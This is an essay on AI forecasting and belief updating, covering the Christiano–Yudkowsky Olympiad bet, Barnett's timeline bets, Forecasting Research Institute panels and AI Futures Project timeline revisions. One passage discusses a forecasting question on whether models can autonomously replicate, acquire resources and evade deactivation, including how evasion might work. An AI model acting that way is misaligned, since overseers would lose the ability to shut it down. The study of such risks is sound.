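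Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected several years of visibly faster economic growth first. Yudkowsky thought a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from modest effects to overwhelming power, was more likely.

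In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a nearer event on which their predictions differed. Yudkowsky suggested several that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly collect his winnings until just before the world ended. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which Christiano had competed in 2008. In this annual contest, school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems.

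Christiano put the chance that an AI could win a gold medal at any Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked no money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, written in early 2022, Christiano set out how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. The last column below follows from his figures and his 8%, though he did not give it himself.

| Claim | Christiano's probability in 2022 | After a gold medal | After no gold medal |
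|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 24% |
| Takeoff will be hard | 30% | 50% | 28% |

He also said that a gold medal would suggest his error bars were too narrow, and would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit".

A bronze or silver medal would not change his view, because he gave that outcome perhaps a 20% chance, much higher than gold. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problem, his view would shift in the same direction but less far. He gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 unless that was geometry, or unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In either case, the hardest would be problem 3.

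### One bit of evidence

Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who trusted them equally beforehand should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal, moving from 50% to 67% in his favour. This doubling of the odds is one bit of evidence. Christiano had given a 92% probability to no gold medal, and Yudkowsky 84%. That ratio is only about 1.1, or an eighth of a bit, so the lack of a gold medal would move the observer to 52% in Christiano's favour.

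Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more credit than this for a win, and asked him to name a higher probability in advance if so. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits if there was a gold medal and lost nearly half a bit if there wasn't. He did not raise his figure, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

The result of the bet probably provides less than one bit of evidence about whose theory of AI is right. Christiano first wrote that if Yudkowsky won, Yudkowsky's opinions should get twice the weight of his own, but he moved the remark to a footnote after a reader called it far too strong. He agreed that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, not their theories. An observer might think there was only a one-in-four chance that the two men's forecasts followed from their theories, and that otherwise a gold medal was 12% likely whoever was right. The medal would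 then have a probability of 13% on Yudkowsky's theory and 11% on Christiano's, so a win should raise the observer's confidence in Yudkowsky's theory from 50% to 54%.

The subject was also somewhat removed from their main disagreement. Christiano pointed out that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. Few people had invested in the field, so it could not test his belief that progress is smooth where many people are working and a lot of money is at stake. They had looked for better questions but could not agree on any.

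### Five problems out of six

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced that experimental language models had solved the first five problems of that year's Olympiad. Each scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Panels of forecasters had also thought a gold-medal score unlikely. The Olympiad's markers graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

A reader of Christiano's post had opened a market on the bet at Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions. One commenter at first doubted that OpenAI's announcement met the terms, but another commenter on Christiano's post reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

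Neither man appears to have published much more about it. Christiano doesn't seem to have said whether he raised his probabilities as planned, and Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have said what he thought the win proved. The 2022 figures were also badly out of date. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared since then, so Christiano's 25% had probably changed before anyone won a medal. After the result, one reader of the original post wrote that they had lost track of which views had produced the disagreement.

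### Was the medal too easy?

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the choice of problems made that year's contest a poor test. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of every problem. He rated the five that the models solved from 5 to 25 and the sixth at 50, which he calls "brutal". Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

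AI had already solved harder problems than those five. A Google model had solved a problem rated 30 for difficulty from an American contest earlier in 2025, and Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. No model found even the right answer to problem 6. The models' reliability impressed Epoch AI, since they had a single submission for each problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

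Christiano's 8% already allowed for an easy year. In the comments on his 2022 post, he wrote that with four contests to choose from, one would probably suit machines, and that this possibility "dominates" the chance of a gold medal. The kind of luck that Epoch AI describes therefore cannot cancel the bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor.

The condition about the hardest problem is more favourable to Epoch AI's argument. Under Christiano's rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was problem 6, which both models failed to solve. In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, but that was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under the rule the hardest was problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. AlphaProof also took far longer than the contest allows. Christiano's prediction about the hardest problem therefore held, and by his own terms he needed to make only the smaller update, though he never said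 how much smaller it would be.

Epoch AI also measured from a later starting point, asking what the medals added to what people knew in June 2025, whereas Christiano had said how a medal would change the beliefs he held in early 2022. If models could nearly perform at medal level by the spring of 2025, the ability arrived even sooner than the medals suggest, which makes his 8% forecast look worse.

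The same history fits his wider view better. He had planned to raise his probability of a hard takeoff because a gold medal would suggest that progress depends more on concentrated engineering effort than on the smooth growth of machine learning. Instead, general-purpose language models from two companies won the medals in the same week, after months of steady improvement by such models on contest problems. This looks more like the gradual progress he had expected, so he would have had good reason to raise that probability by less than he had promised.

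### Barnett's earlier bet against fast progress

Nine months before he bet on AI passing Caplan's exams, Barnett offered to bet against rapid progress. In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu responded with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed seven events. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of the seven would happen by 2026, or three to one in their favour that no more than one would happen by 2030.

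By November 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose, and he went through the list explaining what he had got wrong:

| Event | Barnett's later verdict |
|---|---|
| AI scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test | The trend already pointed past this |
| A developer spends about $1 billion of computing, or 10³⁰ operations, training one model | Likely if computing kept growing at the same rate |
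| AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| AI scores above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass |
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot handles ordinary dishes reliably at close to human speed | Still a good prediction |
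| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than this in a lifetime |

Two people took the bet. One put up $500 at even odds for 2026, and the other risked $1,500 to win $500 on the 2030 version. Several readers objected that the offer did not contradict the post it answered, since someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no reason to accept odds that require 75% confidence in a related claim. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet but thought it worth making, because at those odds he needed to win only one time in four to break even. He didn't think expecting to lose committed him to short AI timelines, because he saw a huge gap between passing benchmarks and changing the economy.

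In June 2022 a Google model called Minerva scored about 50% on MATH, where the best earlier result had been 6.9%. Barnett downloaded the problems, found that many were simple, and at first concluded that the test was easy rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%, but brought his forecast for AGI forward by only a few years. One of his opponents offered to let him replace MATH with a harder test at the same odds, and he declined.

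Barnett was right about MATH. But he later found that he had misjudged six of the seven items on the list in the same direction, and six separate excuses are less believable than one. In a comment on the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, someone, evidently Barnett, admitted that "my AI timelines were simply too long" and that he had chosen the milestones carelessly.

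He conceded in March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out and almost three years before the deadline. Besiroglu conceded that December. Neither had clearly lost under the original wording when they conceded. They would have lost by July 2025, because models had passed 90% on MATH in 2024 and the Olympiad medals counted as a second event.

Barnett had once expected AI to radically transform human life by about 2070. By 2023 his median estimate was 2047, and he thought the mid-2030s most likely. One reader argued that he should go further and accept the claim he had bet against, that AI would be extremely dangerous by 2025–2029. The bet gave him little reason to do so, because he had expected to lose the 2030 version even if timelines were long. Losing it was therefore at most about twice as likely if timelines were short. Someone who began at 30% on short timelines should have ended no higher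 than about 46%.

It is harder to tell how far Besiroglu moved. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, he gave a 65% chance of explosive growth once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, but the estimate does not show when he expected that to happen. Two years later he and Barnett helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

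## Forecasting panels: do near-term surprises change long-term views of AI?

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on the Mathematical Olympiad because they could not find a question closer to their real disagreement. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, paid 22 people to spend eight weeks looking for better questions about AI risk. The institute has also scored forecasts from a large tournament it held in 2022, and since 2025 it has surveyed a standing panel of experts. All three projects recorded people's probability estimates before the events, which hardly anyone did in the disputes over automation, nuclear power and genetic engineering.

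### Eight weeks of argument

For a 2023 study reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited two groups of 11 people. The groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The "concerned" group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

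The participants debated on a forum and met opponents one to one on video calls, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, members of each group could summarise the other group's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of what followed.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed their change to events outside the study. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these three had expected. The arguments therefore account for less than the full five-point fall.

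The participants also had to look for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the best into questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Those two numbers and a participant's current estimate of the chance of catastrophe determine what that estimate should become if the event doesn't happen, so each answer specified how the participant should update in either case.

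### How much an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions with two measures. One is the value of information, which is how much a person can expect to learn about catastrophe from a question's answer. In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. On average, she expects her estimate to move by five to six percentage points.

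The researchers compare this with what Alice would learn from an oracle who told her for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. They measure both on a logarithmic scale, because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. On this scale, Alice would learn about 2% as much from the answer as from the oracle. The concerned group's best questions scored about the same.

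The value of discrimination measures how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. It is negative if they can expect to end up further apart. By this measure, one of the best questions concerned METR, an organisation, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could do three things:

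- "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", or copying themselves without human help
- "effectively acquire resources"
- "successfully evade being deactivated" when operating "in the wild"

Rosenberg and colleagues work through this question for a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
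| Chance that an evaluator finds all three abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if so | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is, so the researchers take the geometric mean of their odds (15:85 and 31.5:68.5), which gives a probability of about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, which is one point, or between 4% and 5%, smaller than now. The published figure is 5.35% because the researchers again use a logarithmic scale, which measures how much each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right.

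### Why the best question closes so little of the gap

If an evaluator found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected convergence comes from the case where no evaluator finds them by 2030 and Yael becomes a little less worried.

The median sceptic was more responsive than Blake and would have raised their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% after a finding. But this sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, so the tenfold rise adds little to the expected convergence. Anyone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can consistently see at most a 10% chance of later raising that to 1%, because a higher chance would put their average expected forecast above 0.1%.

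If evaluators found nothing, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop only from 25% to about 23%, since AI would still have 70 years to become dangerous. The group disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

An onlooker could learn more from the answer than the participants expected to. The median sceptic gave the finding a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Someone who started out trusting the two groups equally on near-term AI should be about 96% confident in the concerned group's view after a positive finding, and about 57% confident in the sceptics' view if 2030 passes without one. That confidence applies only to the next few years, so the onlooker would still have to decide how much it should affect their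 view of 2100.

In May 2026, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert three hours and six minutes, with an 80% success rate. This result bears indirectly on the question, which requires an evaluator to conclude that models can rent servers, install copies of themselves and earn the money to pay for the servers. A model that can do longer tasks without help is better equipped to do these things, but the length of the software tasks it can complete does not establish that it can do any of them.

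The third ability, avoiding deactivation, could also cause an argument over resolution. It could be read as keeping spare copies on several companies' servers, or as surviving inside a secure data centre while its owners try to remove the model, which is far harder. One sceptic objected that models might barely have the abilities, and that having them would not mean using them to harm anyone. Giving these reasons years before any ruling is more honest than thinking of them afterwards, but because a positive answer might not worry him, the question is a weaker signpost for him.

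### Trusting one's own side

Each group's most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become more worried if the typical superforecaster from the 2022 tournament came to give AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change.

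These answers may be reasonable, since people whose judgement you trust will probably have changed their minds because of good evidence, even if you can't yet say what it will be. But such a question leaves other people to decide what evidence should change their minds. If everyone in a group is waiting for the others to become worried, a surprising event may persuade none of them.

Several popular signposts had no value for the median member of either group, including American economic growth averaging at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and a law requiring companies to test AI systems before releasing them. A question about AI solving novel mathematics problems also had no value for the median sceptic, and gave the median concerned participant only 0.3% of the value the oracle would.

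The groups disagreed less about how powerful AI would become than about how soon it would matter. The median forecast in both groups was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. The groups were much closer on the chance of a wider range of disasters, such as AI halving the population, over the next thousand years. The concerned group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Unless progress is extremely fast, the two groups can learn little from events before 2030 about the centuries between 2045 and 2450.

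Sceptics and concerned participants also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned participants replied that history is a poor guide to something unprecedented, and that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

### Whether people would do what they said

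A person's prediction of how an event would change their view is useful only if they meant it, and some predictions in the 2023 study changed when participants were asked again and given more time. Participants first spent about ten minutes considering what they would think if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median concerned participant said this would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When the researchers asked again and allowed about an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

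Some people also changed their estimates when they had said they wouldn't. Concerned forecasters often expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet the three who credited outside events lowered theirs because of political attention alone. Unlike Tetlock's experts, who mostly updated less than their own figures required, these three updated more.

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who support rival theories design a study together and agree beforehand how they will test their predictions. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects and asked whether either side had changed its views by the end. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers classed as complicated. One scholar said that people "don't seem to change their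 minds much" but become a little more open.

These figures are probably too favorable. Everyone who replied came from a project that had been published or was close to completion, and most of the 87 people contacted did not take part. The answers are also self-reports, and beliefs were not measured before and after. Tetlock and Clark have long promoted the method, though they are frank about its disappointing results.

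The most troubling result is that no scholar said the evidence had favoured the opponent, while five complained that their opponent had not changed enough. Many of the experiments ended in something like a draw, with each theory right in some conditions, and scholars who had lost may have been less willing to answer. But if either side could have won the rest, some of the 29 should have lost. The authors recommend a neutral arbiter and a detailed record of what each side believes and would conclude. The 2023 study had such a record, and most of its participants' predictions can be checked in 2030.

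### Accuracy in the 2022 tournament

In the 2022 tournament that supplied the sceptics, 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons answered 172 questions. The institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as forecasts, but the superforecasters and experts did not persuade each other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

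By 2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
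| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on every question. The four results aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. It is more accurate to treat them as one surprise, which favours the experts by between two and four to one. Multiplying the four ratios together, as if the results were independent, would favour the experts by about 65 to one.

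Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason may be that experts tended to expect rapid progress in other technologies too, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Individual forecasters from both groups also failed to do better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

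The institute then checked whether people who had made accurate near-term forecasts differed from the others in their views about risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the results give no good reason to adopt the long-term views of the most accurate forecasters.

This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the accuracy scores also covered hydrogen prices, carbon capture and weapons. Someone could forecast AI very well and still score poorly overall. On the AI questions alone, the more accurate group was also the more worried one, but comparing two groups can't show that the worry and the accuracy had the same cause. Another batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance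 and experts 9%.

### The same people nine months later

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, offers a more direct test because the institute can ask the same people the same question again. In summer 2025, the institute asked panellists how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

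The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all participants, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% gave an answer more than a point higher, and 11% gave one more than a point lower.

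One point on this scale separates credit cards from electricity, so some of the 74% may have changed their minds considerably. The level that superforecasters most often thought most likely rose from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026. On average they moved about twice as far as the experts, which closed just over half of the gap between the two groups. The groups converged more than the participants in the 2023 study did, and they did so without any organised debate.

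The survey can't show whether panellists changed their views enough, because they had not said in 2025 what they would conclude if AI improved by a given amount. Almost as many people made large moves down as up, which suggests that some of the changes were noise. People asked to place AI between electricity and agriculture may well give a different answer nine months later without having learned anything.

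The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a surprise result of just over three hours for Mythos, so most of the rise expected for the year had already happened. In the same survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

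That date is a forecast of when more than half of LEAP's own panellists will agree that AGI exists, so respondents have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out about an earlier question, and the institute corrected its account.

### The Riemann hypothesis

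In its second survey, in August and September 2025, LEAP asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carried a $1 million prize. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts among the respondents. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one of the problems by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

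On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Bauschard (2026) reported in *The Riemann Hypothesis Has (Likely) Fallen*. Volunteers who maintain Lean, a system for checking mathematics by computer, verified the proof within days.

The median expert's 60% forecast looks fairly good if judged only by whether AI solved the problem by 2040, but the proof came more than 13 years before that deadline. If an expert thought that AI had the same chance of solving the problem each year until it succeeded, 60% by 2040 implies only about a 7% chance of success by November 2026. Experts who expected AI to keep improving should have given an even lower chance, because they would have assigned more of the 60% to later years. Judging forecasts only by a distant deadline can therefore miss a surprise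 as large as the Olympiad medals.

In a post quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the challenge "most often named in advance as a warning sign" and said that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035. But people can call something a warning sign without specifying how worried anyone should become when it appears. When participants in the 2023 study had to put numbers on a broader question about AI and mathematics, they expected the answer to change their views of catastrophe very little.

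LEAP's ninth survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives a better idea of how a surprise like this might affect long-term views. In May and June 2026 the institute asked about the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert said 2% if progress to 2030 was slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and 10% if it was rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical work.

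Suppose a panellist accepted both figures and put the chance of rapid progress at 20% and of slow progress at 80%. Their overall estimate of catastrophe would be 3.6%. If the Riemann proof doubled the chance of rapid progress to 40%, the estimate should rise to 5.2%. That is a large relative change, but easy to miss in a survey where people often give round numbers. Even learning for certain whether progress would be rapid or slow would give this panellist only about 7% of what Alice's oracle would, although it could raise the estimate to 10%. So a crux that scores only 5% by these measures can still matter a great deal if the unlikely answer turns out to be true.

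The panel was also more hopeful about a future with faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth survey, in which the median expert put American life expectancy in 2100 at 85 if AI progress to 2030 was slow and 95 if it was rapid. Someone impressed by the proof should therefore become more worried and more optimistic, and a question about AI's overall effect could miss both changes.

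The ninth and tenth surveys closed in June and July 2026, months before the proof, so they record what many panel members thought beforehand but not how the panel responded. If the institute asks the same people the same questions again, it can compare their new estimates with the ones they gave for a world of rapid progress.

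## AI timelines: what forecasters and sceptics said would change their minds

Survey panels report averages and seldom ask each member for reasons. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, instead publishes its members' AI timelines every few months and explains each change. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which an AI company automates its programming, then its research, and develops AI far beyond human ability during 2027. Twelve days later, the Knight First Amendment Institute published the best-known statement of the opposite view, *AI as Normal Technology* by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Both camps have since given their interpretations of events in 2026.

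### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance, were later. Many readers still took 2027 as the group's forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. The authors left the scenario in 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change".

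By AGI the group means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland then moved as follows:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | An argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work; early versions of their own model |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | No great leap in 2025; corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
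| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in the length of tasks AI can do |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all the authors | (same range) | METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research |

In August 2025 Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had thought AI might advance very fast that year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that such fast progress might have meant a "time horizon" of eight hours by then. The time horizon is METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete with 50% success. AI had not reached eight hours. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically, so progress had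 sped up, but by less than he had thought possible. Greenblatt gave the eight-hour figure as an illustration while explaining his change of view, so it is a weaker signpost than if he had published it in January and committed to a response.

Lifland moved his dates later mostly because the group corrected mistakes in its own model. That is a good reason to change a forecast, but nobody can name such mistakes in advance.

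The AI Futures Project's revision of April 2026 came closest to following a named signpost. The group had built its model around METR's time horizons, so it was known in advance how new measurements would change the forecast. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

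Roughly a third of that revision had nothing to do with the measurements. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time. He cut this to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6, a new Anthropic model, had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. His impression may have been right, but he had not said beforehand what would make him lower the requirement.

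In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they stopped relying mainly on time horizons because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. They now preferred "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and added a third method based on revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to each, and the group admitted that its members might have leaned towards what they already believed.

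### A speed-up the model had nearly ruled out

By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five months ahead of the scenario. They called METR's report the biggest reason for their new forecasts.

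Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Now all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

They had not said in advance that a report of this kwould move them so far, but their old model implied roughly how much it should. The model simulates many possible futures, which differ in the speed-up at each date and in when the superhuman researcher arrives. Among the futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median arrival date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, which they also consulted, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

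But even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. Discarding futures in this way treats 1.7 as an exact measurement, while METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only about 1.2. Someone who gave the larger figure a 4% chance would need evidence 24 times as likely if that figure was right as if it was wrong to reach even odds. An estimate with such a wide range is probably not evidence that strong.

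The model gave this event a probability of under 4%, which is also a reason to suspect the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in it but reached no firm conclusion. If the model is faulty, METR's figure is easier to believe, but the February 2027 date is less reliable because it comes from the same model.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported nine days later that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The article is about AI speeding up AI research, which had also led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast. If both groups were responding to the same evidence, their agreement does not count as independent confirmation.

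### What would count against "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because people, companies and laws change slowly however capable the software becomes. Interest in their essay surged after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that these new supporters had misunderstood the argument, which had never depended on progress in capabilities stalling. For the same reason, they wrote, a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of their views.

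Their refusal of unfavourable evidence is more credible because they also turn down evidence that seems to favour them, which is unusual in a dispute. But they acknowledge in a footnote to the same article that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A breakthrough that makes self-improvement more likely should therefore lower confidence in the thesis. A reader might be 80% confident in the thesis if AI doesn't achieve self-improvement and 40% confident if it does. If the reader gives self-improvement a 10% chance, their overall confidence is 76%. A breakthrough that raised that chance to 40% should lower their confidence to 64%.

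They also made two predictions that someone could check:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

By late 2026 the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as professional forecasters. The first prediction is therefore close to failing, and whether it fails may depend on how "meaningfully" is interpreted. The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, because a valid test would require researchers to talk volunteers into harming themselves in some way.

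The condition about self-improvement has become more prominent. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere near it and said their view did not depend on it, because a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the machine. By July 2026 Narayanan was telling a machine-learning conference that people should take it seriously (*What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan 2026). He said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, and gave self-improvement as an example. He still said no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

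On the day that the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study the prospects of self-improvement, the pace of adoption and the bottlenecks between the two. They repeated that human and organisational change would limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities would. They have not defined self-improvement, and whether that signpost has already been reached depends on the definition. A 1.7-fold speed-up would count if self-improvement means AI making a large contribution to its successors, but not if it means AI doing the work without people.

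Narayanan and Kapoor's original reason for expecting slow change concerns adoption, but the two camps disagree even about how fast adoption has been. People who think it has been rapid cite ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from changing how one works, and that almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. They noticed that each side was becoming more certain as evidence accumulated, as Plous's readers did after reading identical accounts of a breakdown.

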